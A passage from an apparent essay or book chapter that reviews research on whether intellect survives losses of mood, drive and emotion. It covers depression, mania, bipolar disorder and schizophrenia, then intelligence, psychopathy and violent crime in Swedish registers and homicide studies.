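Most of the deficits remain after mood recovers, which suggests that low mood does not cause them. *Cognitive function following a major depressive episode* (2019), a meta-analysis by Semkovska and colleagues, combined 252 studies of 11,882 people who had recovered from an episode and 8,533 healthy people. The recovered patients did worse on 55 of 75 measures. Most of these deficits were small or medium, but three were large. Two of these came from a test in which people hear a short story and repeat it immediately (a gap of 0.81 SD) and after a delay (0.88 SD).

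On untimed tests of intellectual functioning, however, the recovered patients did as well as healthy people. An episode of depression therefore seems to leave the ability to reason largely intact, even when it makes people slower and more forgetful. The patients' moods had recovered by the time they took the tests, so these results aren't evidence of reasoning without emotion.

The meta-analysis also found bigger deficits in people who had been depressed more often, which suggests that each episode does some lasting harm. *Characterizing neurocognitive impairment in young people with major depression* describes an earlier meta-analysis by Bora and colleagues that found deficits of 0.39 to 0.59 SD after recovery but no link with the number of episodes. Even if the link is real, it could exist because poorer cognition makes people more likely to relapse.

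Following the same patients over time should help show whether thinking improves as depression lifts. *Change in Cognitive Function over the Course of Major Depressive Disorder* (Ahern, White and Slattery, 2025) combined 69 studies that tested a total of 4,639 patients at least twice, 12 weeks or more apart. On over 95% of the measures, any improvement was small, negligible or too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Some of it may have come from practice, since people tend to do better on a test they have taken before. Patients whose depression lifted more also improved more on about a quarter of the types of test.

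Mood and thinking are less closely connected than they would be if depressed people did badly on tests simply because they felt low. The illness may still damage memory separately from mood, or the same people may be prone to both problems from the start. Recovery may also be less complete than it looks, because researchers usually count someone as recovered once her symptom score falls below a threshold. She may no longer feel sad but still find it hard to take an interest in anything.

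### Mania

Mania changes motives in almost the opposite direction to depression, often within days or weeks. A cautious librarian, for example, might start sleeping three hours a night and feel wonderful. She tells her colleagues she should be running the library, spends her savings on a café lease, and screams at her brother when he asks to see the figures. Two months later, after treatment, she is cautious again and horrified by what she did.

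Her drive, confidence and readiness to get angry all rose and then fell, though her genes, upbringing and education stayed the same. *Toward an Understanding of Decision Making in Severe Mental Illness* attributes many of manic people's conflicts with others to grandiosity and recklessness. Mania can greatly change a person's motives while she keeps her language, her memories and most of what she has learned.

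Cognitive capacity does not stay fixed in people with bipolar disorder. *A meta-analytic investigation of neurocognitive deficits in bipolar illness* (Kurtz and Gerraty, 2009) found that they had cognitive deficits even in remission. They were worse at learning verbal material during manic and depressive episodes, and in depression they also had more trouble listing words that begin with a given letter.

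The result for mania is informative because manic people do not lack drive. If low motivation were the only reason for poor scores in mood disorders, mania should improve them. But manic people are also easily distracted, and high drive improves a test score only if the person directs it at the test. A manic woman might instead use her energy to tell the examiner about her café.

### Bipolar disorder between episodes

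The largest recent review, *Domain-specific cognitive function in euthymic bipolar disorder* (Swidzinski, Tsapekos and colleagues, 2025), combined 75 studies of 4,404 patients in remission and 4,037 healthy people ("euthymic" means neither manic nor depressed). The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula for overlapping scores to the review's findings.

| Type of test | Average deficit (SD) | Patients expected above the healthy average |
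|---|---|---|
| Verbal memory | 0.70 | 24% |
| Executive function | 0.69 | 25% |
| Visual and spatial memory | 0.68 | 25% |
| Attention and processing speed | 0.64 | 26% |
| Working memory | 0.61 | 27% |
| General cognition | 0.58 | 28% |
| Estimated IQ before the illness | 0.24 | 41% |

Researchers often estimate a person's IQ before an illness by asking them to read aloud words with irregular spellings, such as "debt", because people usually keep this skill when other abilities decline. The estimated gap before the illness is 0.24 SD, or about 4 IQ points, while the current gap in general cognition is 0.58 SD, or about 9 points. This suggests that patients lose the equivalent of about 5 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies, none of which tested the patients before they fell ill.

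Kraepelin was therefore only partly right that manic-depressive illness spares the intellect. Swidzinski and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of patients have a severe impairment in at least one area. Medication might contribute, since only about 9% of the patients took no psychiatric drugs and half took antipsychotics. However, the same review cites an earlier analysis of individual patients' data that found no link between medication and impairment.

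Researchers who use school records don't need to estimate earlier ability. *Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder* (MacCabe and colleagues, 2010) followed more than 700,000 people who finished compulsory schooling in Sweden between 1988 and 1997. Those with excellent grades were nearly four times as likely as those with average grades to be admitted to hospital with bipolar disorder later, though the link seemed to hold only for men. Those with the worst grades had nearly twice the risk of the average group. Only 280 people in the cohort, about 4 in 10,000, were admitted with the disorder, so admission was very rare even among the best students.

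The Swedish results do not necessarily conflict with a slightly low average IQ before the illness. If future patients are overrepresented among both the best and the worst pupils, their average can be close to normal or a little below. The results also show that people with a strong intellect can later develop an illness that severely disrupts emotion and motivation.

The higher risk among excellent pupils is harder to explain. High intelligence and bipolar disorder may share some causes. But grades also depend on effort, and a boy who can work on an essay until three in the morning without feeling tired may do very well at school and be more prone to mania for the same reason. In that case, his grades reflect drive as well as ability and are a poor way to separate the two.

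### Choosing whether to make an effort

A direct way to measure motivation is to see how hard people will work for a reward. Michael Treadway and his colleagues designed a task in which people repeatedly choose between an easy job and a hard one. The easy job is to press a button 30 times in seven seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand, for a possible $1. The hard job is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for a possible $1.24 to $4.30.

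Before each choice, the screen shows how much the hard job would pay and the chance that a completed job will pay anything, which is 12%, 50% or 88%. Suppose the hard job offers $4. At 88%, it is worth $3.52 on average and the easy job is worth $0.88, so the extra effort earns $2.64. At 12%, the extra effort earns only $0.36. The session also has a time limit, so someone who always picks the hard job will complete fewer jobs. A sensible player picks the hard job when the reward is large and likely, and the easy job otherwise.

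*Effort-based decision-making in major depressive disorder* (Treadway et al., 2012) reported that depressed people chose the harder task less often than healthy people did, and that their choices depended less on the size and likelihood of the reward. A depressed person might understand that $4 is more than $1 and still not feel that the difference is worth the extra effort.

This looks like a loss of motivation in people who can still do the arithmetic, but the task cannot fully separate motivation from ability. Someone who has trouble holding two amounts and a percentage in mind will also respond less to them, and depression can make physical effort more tiring. A better test would check that each patient could identify the more valuable option, and would adjust the number of presses to her strength and speed.

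*Toward an Understanding of Decision Making in Severe Mental Illness* lists two related problems in depression: patients have trouble learning to avoid bad outcomes, and they weigh present and future rewards abnormally. Most people value a future reward less than an immediate one, and may take $80 now over $100 in a year. Someone who discounts the future more steeply than most has less reason to study or do anything else whose benefits come slowly.

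### Whether low motivation explains the low scores

If depressed people make less effort for money, they may also make less effort on a memory test that offers no reward, as Kraepelin suspected of his patients on the letter test. Dam and colleagues raise the same possibility. Their patients fell further behind healthy people as the memory test went on, perhaps because they forgot more, or because they grew tired or apathetic.

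In *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, Duckworth and colleagues (2011) combined experiments that had randomly offered some people a reward for doing well on an IQ test. The rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 SD, or nearly 10 IQ points, with larger gains among people with lower initial scores. The average gain is about as large as the biggest average deficit Rock and colleagues found in depression, so a lack of effort could in principle explain the whole deficit.

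*Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (Bates and Gignac, 2022) reports a much smaller effect in healthy adult volunteers who were offered money for good performance. If this is right, ordinary differences in effort can explain only a small part of the deficit in depression.

Neither result settles the matter for patients. Adults who volunteer for a test are probably already trying fairly hard, so a bonus cannot add much effort. A depressed woman who can barely get out of bed may start out trying much less. Researchers could pay depressed and healthy people for correct answers and see whether the gap in their scores narrows. If it did, part of the deficit would be motivational. If it did not, the patients might lack the ability, or they might not care about the money, as Treadway's results suggest.

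The pattern of deficits is also hard to explain by low effort alone. Recovered patients score normally on untimed intellectual tests, which are often long and demanding. Patients who weren't trying should do badly on those too. Their poor memory for stories is more likely to be a real loss, or a weakness they had before they became ill.

Low effort, medication and comparison with unusually able healthy volunteers would all exaggerate how much ability patients have lost. Other features of the research could hide a loss. People too ill to sit through testing are rarely included in these studies, and Dam and colleagues left out tests of attention and planning because their patients had limited stamina. An examiner also supplies some of the motivation that patients lack, as the bookkeeper's daughter did, so a depressed chemist may solve every problem in an hour's test but leave her own research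 untouched for months.

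## Thinking and feeling in schizophrenia

Kraepelin thought that schizophrenia damaged emotion and will much more than intellect. If he was right, many people with schizophrenia should be able to think well but want very little. Later testing suggests that such people exist but are less common than he believed. On average, patients with schizophrenia do worse on cognitive tests than people with depression or bipolar disorder.

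### The average deficit

In 1998 Heinrichs and Zakzanis combined more than 200 studies and found that patients scored an average of 0.92 SD below healthy people, which implies that about 18% of patients would score above the healthy average. *Neuropsychological functioning in inpatients with major depression or schizophrenia* reports a gap of over 0.60 SD on all 22 measures. In *Cognitive deficits in schizophrenia*, Fioravanti, Bianchi and Cinti (2012) combined 247 papers and found deficits in memory, attention, language, executive function and general ability. The deficits varied greatly in size between studies, partly because researchers tested different kinds of patients in different ways.

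*Cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* puts the gap at about 1 SD in any one area of cognition, but about 1.5 SD when researchers combine the areas into an overall score. Patients have not lost more overall than they have in each area. A healthy person who does badly on one test often does better on another, so healthy people's overall scores are closer together than their scores on a single test. The same loss therefore looks larger in SDs. If patients are *d* SDs behind on each of *k* tests, and every two tests have a correlation of *r*, the gap in the combined score is

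*D* = *d* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

If patients score 1 SD below healthy people on each of seven tests, and the tests correlate at 0.35 with each other, *D* is 1.5. Only about 7% of patients would have an overall score above the healthy average.

Patients are especially slow on cognitive tests. In a symbol-coding test, people use a key that pairs digits with symbols to fill in as many symbols as they can in a short time. HMP Global Learning Network reports that symbol coding was still among the most impaired measures in a recent meta-analysis. But according to *Cognitive impairment in schizophrenia*, antipsychotic drugs particularly affect speed, so some of the slowness may come from treatment.

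Cognitive deficits tend to be smaller in bipolar disorder with psychosis than in schizophrenia, and smaller still in psychotic depression. If disturbed emotion directly harmed thinking, we might expect the opposite order, since bipolar disorder and depression are mainly disorders of mood. However, doctors diagnose schizophrenia partly by a marked decline in a person's work or social life, which makes them more likely to give the diagnosis to people who also have trouble thinking.

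### When the deficit appears

*Long-term courses in schizophrenia* estimates that about half of the deficit doctors can measure at the onset of the illness was already present in childhood, with the earliest signs at 18 months. The deficit grows most between the first warning symptoms and the first psychotic episode.

Researchers in New Zealand gave about a thousand children IQ tests between the ages of 7 and 13, and tested them again at 38. The 31 who had developed schizophrenia had an average deficit of 9 IQ points as children and 15 as adults. Most had taken no antipsychotic drugs in the year before the adult test. Their IQs had fallen by about 6 points, compared with about 7 in those who had taken them, so recent medication can't explain most of the decline. The IQs of people in the study who had been depressed more than once did not decline.

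*Neurocognition in first-episode schizophrenia* (2009) combined 47 studies of people in their first episode, whose average age was 25. They already scored 0.64 to 1.20 SD below healthy people on cognitive tests, which is close to the gap in long-standing illness. A newer study, *Associations between childhood trauma, cognitive function, and clinical symptoms in first-episode schizophrenia*, compared 71 first-episode patients with 62 healthy people. It also found deficits in every area it measured, with the largest in attention and speed.

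After that, the deficit seems to change little. *Stability and Course of Neuropsychological Deficits in Schizophrenia* (2001) reports that outpatients' impairments stayed the same whether their symptoms got better or worse. If hallucinations or lack of drive directly lowered test scores, the scores should have risen as these problems eased. The result also counts against Kraepelin's idea that his patients' abilities decayed through disuse, although it may not apply to people who spend their lives in institutions, as many of his patients did.

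*Cognitive impairment across the schizophrenia spectrum* found a gap in verbal learning of 1.59 SD in first-episode patients and 2.68 SD in patients who had had several episodes. The larger gap does not necessarily contradict this picture, because the two groups were different people. Those who recover after one episode never join the second group, so that group would look worse even if nobody's thinking had declined.

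### Patients with normal scores

In *Is it possible to be schizophrenic yet neuropsychologically normal?* (1997), two experienced neuropsychologists rated the test results of 171 outpatients and 63 healthy people without knowing who was a patient. They classified 27% of the patients as normal. These patients resembled the other patients in most respects, which suggests that schizophrenia's cognitive deficits may have different causes from some of its main psychiatric symptoms.

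Other estimates depend heavily on what counts as normal. *Neuropsychological Near Normality and Brain Structure Abnormality in Schizophrenia* gives a range of 20% to 25% across several studies, and *A Brief Assessment of Intelligence Decline in Schizophrenia* says that no more than about 30% of patients have no impairment. Parlar, Heinrichs and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Cognitive "Normality" in Schizophrenia*, found published figures from 0% to 89%. Many patients count as normal if the only requirement is an IQ near 100, but few do if they must score normally on every test in a long battery. The stricter requirement also excludes some healthy people, because each added test is another chance to do badly.

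The most striking exceptions are patients with very high IQs. In *Neurocognitive Decrements are Present in Intellectually Superior Schizophrenia*, Vaskinn, Ueland and colleagues (2014) studied 20 patients in the Oslo area with IQs of 120 or more. Their average IQ was 126, higher than about 95% of the population. On eight other tests, including tests of memory, attention and speed, they scored 0.07 to 0.43 SD below the average healthy person, which is within the normal range.

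But Vaskinn and colleagues also compared these patients with 50 healthy people who had the same average IQ. The patients did worse on all eight tests, by 0.61 to 1.11 SD, and the gaps were about as large as those between patients and healthy people with lower IQs. One earlier study of very able patients found no differences from healthy people and another found the usual ones, but they included only ten and seven such patients.

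Some of the gap that Vaskinn and colleagues found may be a side effect of choosing people by IQ. People chosen for a very high score on one test usually do less well on others, because the choice favours those who are unusually good at that test. The drop is larger in a group with a lower average. So this comparison doesn't show that each of the 20 patients had lost some ability.

### What a normal score can hide

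In the New Zealand study, three of the 31 people with schizophrenia had childhood IQs over 100 that had barely declined by adulthood. All three had still fallen behind on symbol coding, a test of processing speed, by an average of 0.88 SD, including one who scored in the normal range on every adult test. An IQ score combines many abilities, so a person can lose speed and still have a normal total.

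When no early scores exist, estimating a patient's original IQ from a reading test can exaggerate a decline. *Drs. Russell and Murray Reply* points out that the usual reading test cannot give an estimate below 84, even if the person misreads every word. Someone who has had an IQ of 75 all her life would therefore seem to have lost at least 9 points. Many people who develop schizophrenia had below-average scores as children, so the test could make a lifelong weakness look like damage from the illness.

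Even so, a patient with an IQ of 126 can evidently learn and reason better than most people, whatever she could do before. A small decline would matter to whether schizophrenia spares the intellect completely, but to judge whether someone can think well despite disturbed emotion, it is more important to know how well she thinks now and exactly what has happened to her emotions.

### Felt, expressed and anticipated emotion

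Psychiatrists call hallucinations and delusions positive symptoms because they are additions to normal experience. Negative symptoms are losses, including anhedonia, avolition (starting and sustaining little purposeful activity), withdrawal from other people, an inexpressive face and voice, and speaking very little. The first three tend to occur together, as do the last two.

Kring and Moran (2008) reviewed evidence that patients with schizophrenia often feel emotion even when their faces are flat and they make no plans. Anticevic and Corlett (2012) explain in *Cognition-Emotion Dysinteraction in Schizophrenia* that patients rate pleasant or upsetting pictures as about as pleasant, unpleasant or exciting as healthy people do. A meta-analysis of brain scans found little difference between patients and healthy people in how the amygdala responded to emotional material.

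This evidence is limited because patients may give the ratings they think the experimenter expects, and because a photograph is a milder stimulus than a friend's wedding or a parent's death. Anticevic and Corlett also cite some evidence that the brain's basic response to rewards is abnormal. Still, the ratings make it unlikely that most patients have lost the capacity to feel.

Expression is more clearly disturbed. Jeganathan, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Illness Severity in Psychotic Disorders Amplifies Anterior Insula's Sensitivity to Unreciprocated Smiles*, asked patients and healthy people to smile, then showed them a happy or an angry face. The more severely ill patients made smaller smiles. When an angry face followed their smile, their anterior insula also responded more strongly. The researchers think this part of the cortex registers the unpleasant surprise. If so, some patients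 may smile less because they are more sensitive to rejection, rather than because they have no feelings. However, the study measured a correlation, and smiling on instruction is different from smiling spontaneously.

Anticevic and Corlett also describe patients who react too strongly to neutral things that a healthy person would ignore. A man might find a van parked outside his house intensely significant while his face shows nothing. His emotions would then be misdirected as well as hidden.

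The motives that direct ordinary life are more impaired. Suppose a man with schizophrenia laughs throughout a comedy his sister puts on and rates it as highly as she does, but never puts one on himself over the next month. He enjoys comedy but doesn't seek it out, and researchers have several explanations for this.

### Why enjoyment may not lead to action

The man may not look forward to things. Anticevic and Corlett cite work by Gard and others in which patients anticipated less pleasure than healthy people. The man would then enjoy the film once it started but not want to see it beforehand.

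People with schizophrenia may also have a poor memory for pleasure. Strauss and Gold argued in 2012 that people report a present feeling by consulting it, but report what they usually enjoy from memory and general beliefs. Someone who believes that little is fun will say so in an interview, and has little reason to look for fun, even if he enjoyed himself the night before. A psychiatrist who diagnoses anhedonia by interview may therefore be recording a mistaken belief about pleasure rather than an inability to feel it. Strauss and Gold's account fits the evidence, mentioned by Bland and colleagues, that people with schizophrenia have trouble remembering positive material.

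Or he may know that he would enjoy the film but not make the effort to see it. Barch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with the button-pressing task that Treadway used in depression. *Wired for pain, shaped by the mind* (van der Heijden, 2025) summarises several such studies. Patients with psychosis increase their effort less than healthy people do as the reward gets larger or more likely. Patients who increase it least tend to have more severe negative symptoms.

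The man's sister could roughly test these explanations by asking him on Monday how much he expects to enjoy Friday's film, during the film how much he is enjoying it, and a week later how much he enjoyed it. If he lacks anticipation, Monday's rating will be low. If the problem is memory, the last rating will be low, and Monday's may be too, since people base their expectations partly on what they remember. If all three ratings are high and he still never puts on a film, the failure lies between valuing something and acting on it. The stage that fails may differ between patients, and all of them may fail in the same patient.

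A patient can show any of these patterns without having lost emotion altogether, so schizophrenia is a poor test of whether people can think without feeling. It is a better test of whether they can think well with little drive of their own, and the answer to that depends on how closely avolition and cognitive deficits correlate.

### Whether avolition occurs without a cognitive deficit

The most relevant patients have deficit schizophrenia, in which negative symptoms last and are not caused by something else, such as depression or medication. *Cognitive Dysfunctions Measured with the MCCB in Deficit and Non-Deficit Schizophrenia* reports that among 29 such patients, the severity of negative symptoms had almost no correlation with overall cognition (−0.08). Its correlations with particular cognitive abilities ranged from −0.26 to 0.13.

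This evidence that the two are independent is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The study had only 29 people, so a correlation would have to be nearly 0.37 before researchers could confidently distinguish it from chance. Every patient also had marked negative symptoms, which makes any link hard to see.

In *Neurocognitive Impairments in Deficit and Non-Deficit Schizophrenia*, however, patients with the deficit form scored 0.74 to 1.18 SD below other patients with schizophrenia across four areas of cognition. Similarly, in the 1997 study of normal scores, the patients with normal thinking had fewer negative symptoms and socialised more.

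On average, people who have lost more drive have also lost more ability. But an average cannot show that the two losses must occur together. The high-IQ patients in Oslo provide better evidence on whether they must.

| IQ range | Patients | Negative symptoms | Patients' social engagement | Healthy people's social engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–95 | 65 | 16.9 | 99 | 120 |
| 100–115 | 111 | 15.8 | 102 | 121 |
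| 120 or more | 20 | 16.2 | 98 | 121 |

Higher scores mean worse negative symptoms in the third column, but more social engagement in the last two. The patients with superior intellects (IQ 126) had about as many negative symptoms as the other patients and were just as withdrawn, so their social lives were no closer to those of healthy people. Vaskinn and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which patients with superior verbal ability needed more support in the community than equally able healthy people.

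This is fairly good evidence that some people keep a strong intellect despite losing much of their social motivation, but it is weaker evidence about avolition itself. A patient may avoid people out of fear and still work all day on a model railway. The negative symptom scale mixes lack of drive with flat expression, and includes an item on difficulty with abstract thinking, which is a cognitive problem. The scores in the table are also fairly low for a scale that runs from 7 to 49, so these patients did not have the most severe symptoms, such as sitting motionless until spoken to.

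### Low motivation or weak memory

Avolition and poor cognition could be linked because a person with little drive doesn't try on tests. Kraepelin suspected something similar about the letter test. In 2015 Foussias and colleagues found that less motivated outpatients with schizophrenia tended to make less effort during cognitive testing and to score lower. Differences in effort accounted for part of the link between motivation and scores.

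Effort is difficult to measure separately from ability. Researchers often use tests so easy that almost anyone who tries should pass, and take a poor result as a sign of low effort. But a patient with severe memory problems might try hard and still fail. Effort also depends on success, because someone who keeps getting answers wrong may reasonably stop trying.

Low effort cannot easily explain the whole deficit, because children who became ill decades later already had lower scores, and Anticevic and Corlett note that patients' healthy relatives tend to have milder deficits as well. The children may have been less interested in the tests, but low interest is a less plausible explanation for relatives who have no negative symptoms.

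Anticevic and Corlett propose that the cause may partly run in the other direction. To go out and buy the ingredients for a meal, a person has to keep in mind how good the meal will be until he has finished shopping. This takes working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. If the thought of the meal fades by the time he reaches the door, he has no reason to go on. His apparent loss of desire, which looks like a "hot" symptom, would then have a "cold" cause, a failure of working memory.

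The evidence offered for the proposal comes partly from an experiment by Heerey and Gold, which compared how people behaved while looking at an emotional picture with how they behaved when they had to rely on a mental representation of it. Patients' actions matched their reported feelings less well than healthy people's did, and the mismatch was greater in patients with weaker working memory. Patients seemed to have more trouble when the picture was absent, as the proposal predicts. But the crucial comparison, whether the picture's absence affected patients more than healthy people, was not statistically significant.

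The Oslo patients are a problem for both explanations. If low motivation generally severely impaired test performance, people as withdrawn as these should not have scored 126. Their scores for repeating strings of digits were close to the healthy average, so if weak working memory were the main reason for withdrawal, they should have been less withdrawn than the patients with low IQs. Either process could still operate in other patients, or explain avolition but not social withdrawal.

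A third possibility is that the same illness damages both functions separately. *Wired for pain, shaped by the mind* includes a study led by Raquel van Gool of 20 people with schizophrenia-type illnesses and 24 with psychotic bipolar disorder. Those with worse negative symptoms affecting motivation and pleasure also had poorer verbal learning and overall cognition. They tended to have a smaller nucleus accumbens, a brain structure important for reward (correlations of about −0.4). Poorer cognition was correlated with the volume of part of the cerebellum, which had no link with negative symptoms.

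Separate damage would explain why the two problems sometimes occur apart. It would also explain why they often occur together, since a worse illness is likely to affect both parts of the brain. But with 44 patients and many possible measurements, the particular brain regions need confirmation. Treating one problem and watching the other would be a more direct test. If training improved patients' working memory and they then began to make plans, weak memory had probably been holding them back. Paying patients for correct answers would test the opposite explanation, as it would in depression.

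### Reasoning with little drive

Suppose researchers found a woman with schizophrenia who had a high IQ, had shown no intellectual decline since childhood and almost never started anything on her own. Like the bookkeeper, she would show that an adult can reason with little drive of her own, but not that an adult can reason with no motive at all. If she laughed at comedies and cried at sad films, she also would not show that reasoning can work without emotion.

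The researchers would need to consider her medication before accepting even the first conclusion. Antipsychotic drugs mainly block dopamine, which the brain uses in pursuing rewards, and they can cause stiffness and slow movement that resemble a flat expression. If her drive fell only when she began treatment, her case would still show that drive and intellect can be separated, but it would be evidence about the drug's effects rather than about schizophrenia. Drugs can also hide a dissociation by lowering test scores. The patients with normal results in the 1997 study took less anticholinergic medication, which doctors prescribe for the side effects of antipsychotics and which can impair memory.

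A man who has been ill and out of work for twenty years, with a low income and few friends, has had little reason to plan anything or practise difficult thinking. His lack of drive may be partly a result of how he has had to live. People in their first episode are better subjects because they have had less time for this to happen, although many were already withdrawing from school or work before they saw a doctor.

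The samples also probably contain too few people with both severe avolition and high intelligence, the people researchers most need to study, because they may never reply to an invitation. Vaskinn and colleagues invited patients through hospitals, and an intelligent man who stays quietly in his bedroom at his parents' house may have no contact with a hospital for years.

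## Intelligence, psychopathy and violence in population studies

A national register includes people who would never reply to a researcher's invitation. Swedish law used to require young men to take the army's tests at about 18, and Sweden also keeps a register of criminal convictions. By linking the two, researchers can see how closely violence is related to intelligence across most of a generation of men.

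### Violent crime among Swedish men

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) covers 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975, about 80% of the men born there in that period. The army had scored their general ability on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers counted any conviction up to 2009 for a violent offence, from threats and assault to homicide, excluding sexual offences.

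Among the men who had a brother in the study, those never convicted of violence had an average intelligence score of 5.2, and those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8. The gap is 0.7 SD, or about 10 IQ points. If scores are normally distributed, roughly 24% of the men with a violent conviction would score above the average for men without one. Men convicted of robbery or homicide averaged 3.6.

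Violent convictions became rarer at every step up the scale. Frisell and colleagues described the relationship with a probit model, in which a man with a score of *x* has a probability of conviction of

*P* = Φ(*a* + *bx*)

where *a* sets the overall level of crime and *b* measures how strongly conviction depends on ability. They estimated *b* at −0.19. Suppose a man with an average score has a 5% chance of a conviction. A man one SD below him then has a chance of about 10%. His risk is twice as high, but nine out of ten men like him will never have a violent conviction.

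These figures don't show that low intelligence makes men want to hurt people. Two men may be equally furious with their business partners, and the more intelligent one may sue while the other throws a punch. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and do worse under questioning, which would exaggerate the link between low intelligence and violence. Some critics have also suggested that delinquent boys try less hard on IQ tests.

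### Comparing brothers

Poverty, neglect or a chaotic home could both lower a boy's test score and make him more violent. Adjusting for family income, having a single mother and the size of the town hardly changed the result (*b* fell from −0.19 to −0.18), but these are crude measures of childhood. Comparing brothers is a better test because boys who grew up together share most of their home background. If that background explained the whole link, the brother with the lower score would be no more likely to have a conviction.

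Two earlier comparisons of this kind, one of 105 delinquents and one of 411 twins, found no significant link within families. Among 119,195 pairs of full brothers in the Swedish registers, the within-pair *b* was −0.10. If one brother has an average score and a 5% chance of conviction, a brother who scores one SD lower has a chance of about 7%, rather than 10%.

Part of this drop is a statistical side effect. Brothers have similar abilities, so luck on the day of the test accounts for more of the difference between their scores than it does for two unrelated men. If *R* is the test's reliability (the share of the variation in scores that is not due to chance) and *ρ* is the correlation between brothers' scores, then even with no influence from family background we should expect

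*b* within pairs = *b* × (*R* − *ρ*) / (*R* × (1 − *ρ*))

For full brothers, *ρ* was 0.49. With a reliability of 0.9, the expected value is −0.17, and with 0.8 it is −0.14.

| Pairs | Expected *b* if family background has no influence | Observed *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | −0.14 to −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.16 to −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 to −0.17 | −0.16 |

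The link was weaker than expected only among brothers who grew up together, so something in their shared upbringing probably explains part of the link. Among full brothers, it was 60% to 70% as strong as expected.

The remainder may not be an effect of intelligence. Full brothers share only about half of the genetic variants that differ between people, so one brother may inherit both lower intelligence and a more impulsive temperament than the other. Impulsiveness is about as heritable as intelligence, and comparing brothers can't separate their effects.

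The Swedish results mostly support the claim that motives can vary while ability stays fixed. Ability predicts violence, but so loosely that men with the same score can behave very differently. The results do not support the idea that high ability leads to violent motives.

### Psychopathy and IQ

Psychopathy reflects personality more directly than a criminal record does. The modern concept developed from Prichard's "moral insanity" but is much narrower. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote one of the first clinical descriptions in 1941, listed "good intelligence" among its features. Films have since portrayed the psychopath as a criminal mastermind.

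*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies of 46,784 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and IQ. Someone two SDs above average in psychopathy would have an expected IQ only about two points below average. An earlier meta-analysis had found no link, but it left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children. IQ was also weakly correlated with two diagnoses based more on behaviour, antisocial personality disorder (−0.13) and conduct disorder (−0.11).

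The most widely used measure is the Psychopathy Checklist, which assessors complete from an interview and official records. Researchers often divide it into four components, not all of which relate to intelligence in the same way.

| Component | Typical traits | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | charm, lying, manipulation | +0.14 |
| Affective | callousness, no remorse, little empathy | −0.16 |
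| Lifestyle | impulsiveness, need for excitement | −0.05 |
| Antisocial | early and persistent rule-breaking | −0.12 |

The last two correlations could be due to chance, although both components had clearer negative correlations with separate verbal and practical tests (−0.17 to −0.20). Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that the charming, manipulative traits may have given Cleckley the impression of good intelligence.

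The affective component is the most relevant to whether people can think well with less emotion. Callous people score slightly lower than average on intelligence tests, whereas they should score higher if feeling for others mainly got in the way of clear thought. With a correlation of −0.16, people two SDs above average in callousness have an expected IQ of about 95, and about 37% of them would still score above 100. Callousness evidently does not prevent good reasoning, and there is no sign that it helps.

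The results of the studies behind these averages varied more than chance would explain. For example, the correlation between total psychopathy and IQ was −0.19 in samples of women and close to zero in samples of men. The researchers had not expected this difference and call their explanations of it highly speculative.

We would expect a weak correlation if anti-social motives and intelligence varied more or less independently. But it can't show that intelligence would survive without emotion, since everyone in these 94 studies, including the most callous prisoners, had emotions of some kind.

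### Whether callous people do less harm

If emotion were the main source of harm, people with shallow emotions should harm others less. Psychopathy is a reasonable test of this, but an imperfect one because its affective component describes a lack of particular emotions, mainly guilt and sympathy. In bargaining theory terms, a callous person's *w* for other people is close to zero, so he may hurt them without malice.

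In 2002, Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter studied 125 people serving sentences for homicide in Canada. They classified each killing as mainly instrumental (proactive, with no powerful emotional reaction beforehand) or mainly reactive. About 93% of the killings by psychopathic offenders were mainly instrumental, compared with about 48% of those by other offenders.

The result suggests that some of the most serious violence can occur with little anger, though it does not show that psychopathic people kill only in cold blood. *A Meta-Analysis Exploring the Relationship Between Psychopathy and Instrumental Versus Reactive Violence*, published in 2014, combined 53 studies with 8,753 participants and found that psychopathy was moderately related to both planned and reactive violence. It also found some evidence that the interpersonal traits of psychopathy mattered more for planned violence,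 and the impulsive and antisocial traits for reactive violence.

*A Link between Psychopathy Affect and Instrumentality in Homicide* (2022) compared 452 homicides and found that the perpetrators of the 130 instrumental killings scored higher on the affective component of psychopathy than the perpetrators of the 219 reactive ones. Callousness and lack of remorse were the traits that predicted an instrumental killing. The remaining 103 killings had mixed motives, and their perpetrators did not differ from the reactive killers on any component, which supports the doubt about how well researchers can sort violence into two kinds. The evidence on younger offenders is weaker still. The paper cites a study in which violent youths with high psychopathy scores did not use significantly more instrumental violence than others.

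Studies of prisoners have several problems. Assessors who rate callousness from criminal files may score a man higher because he planned his crime, which would make the link between callousness and planning partly circular. Prisoners also have reasons to misrepresent their crimes, since a killing in sudden anger usually sounds less wicked than a planned one. And prisons hold only people who offended and were caught, so a callous estate agent who cheats nobody because he doesn't want to lose his comfortable life will never enter such a sample. Studies that compare killers only with one another therefore can't show how often callousness leads to killing, though they can show how callous people kill.

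Intelligence does not seem to determine which callous people become aggressive. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors* (2019), a study of young violent offenders, intelligence slightly altered the link between the interpersonal traits of psychopathy and a history of aggression, but the model explained only 2.9% of the variation in that history.

Losing emotion can make a person more dangerous, depending on which emotions are lost. Psychopathic people lack some of the feelings that restrain harm but can still become angry, much like the patients who became anti-social after early brain damage. No study of this kind has isolated people who lack guilt, sympathy and anger together. The prison research can't settle whether such people would be harmless or merely calculating, although the planned killings make it hard to assume they would be harmless.

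### What genetic studies can separate

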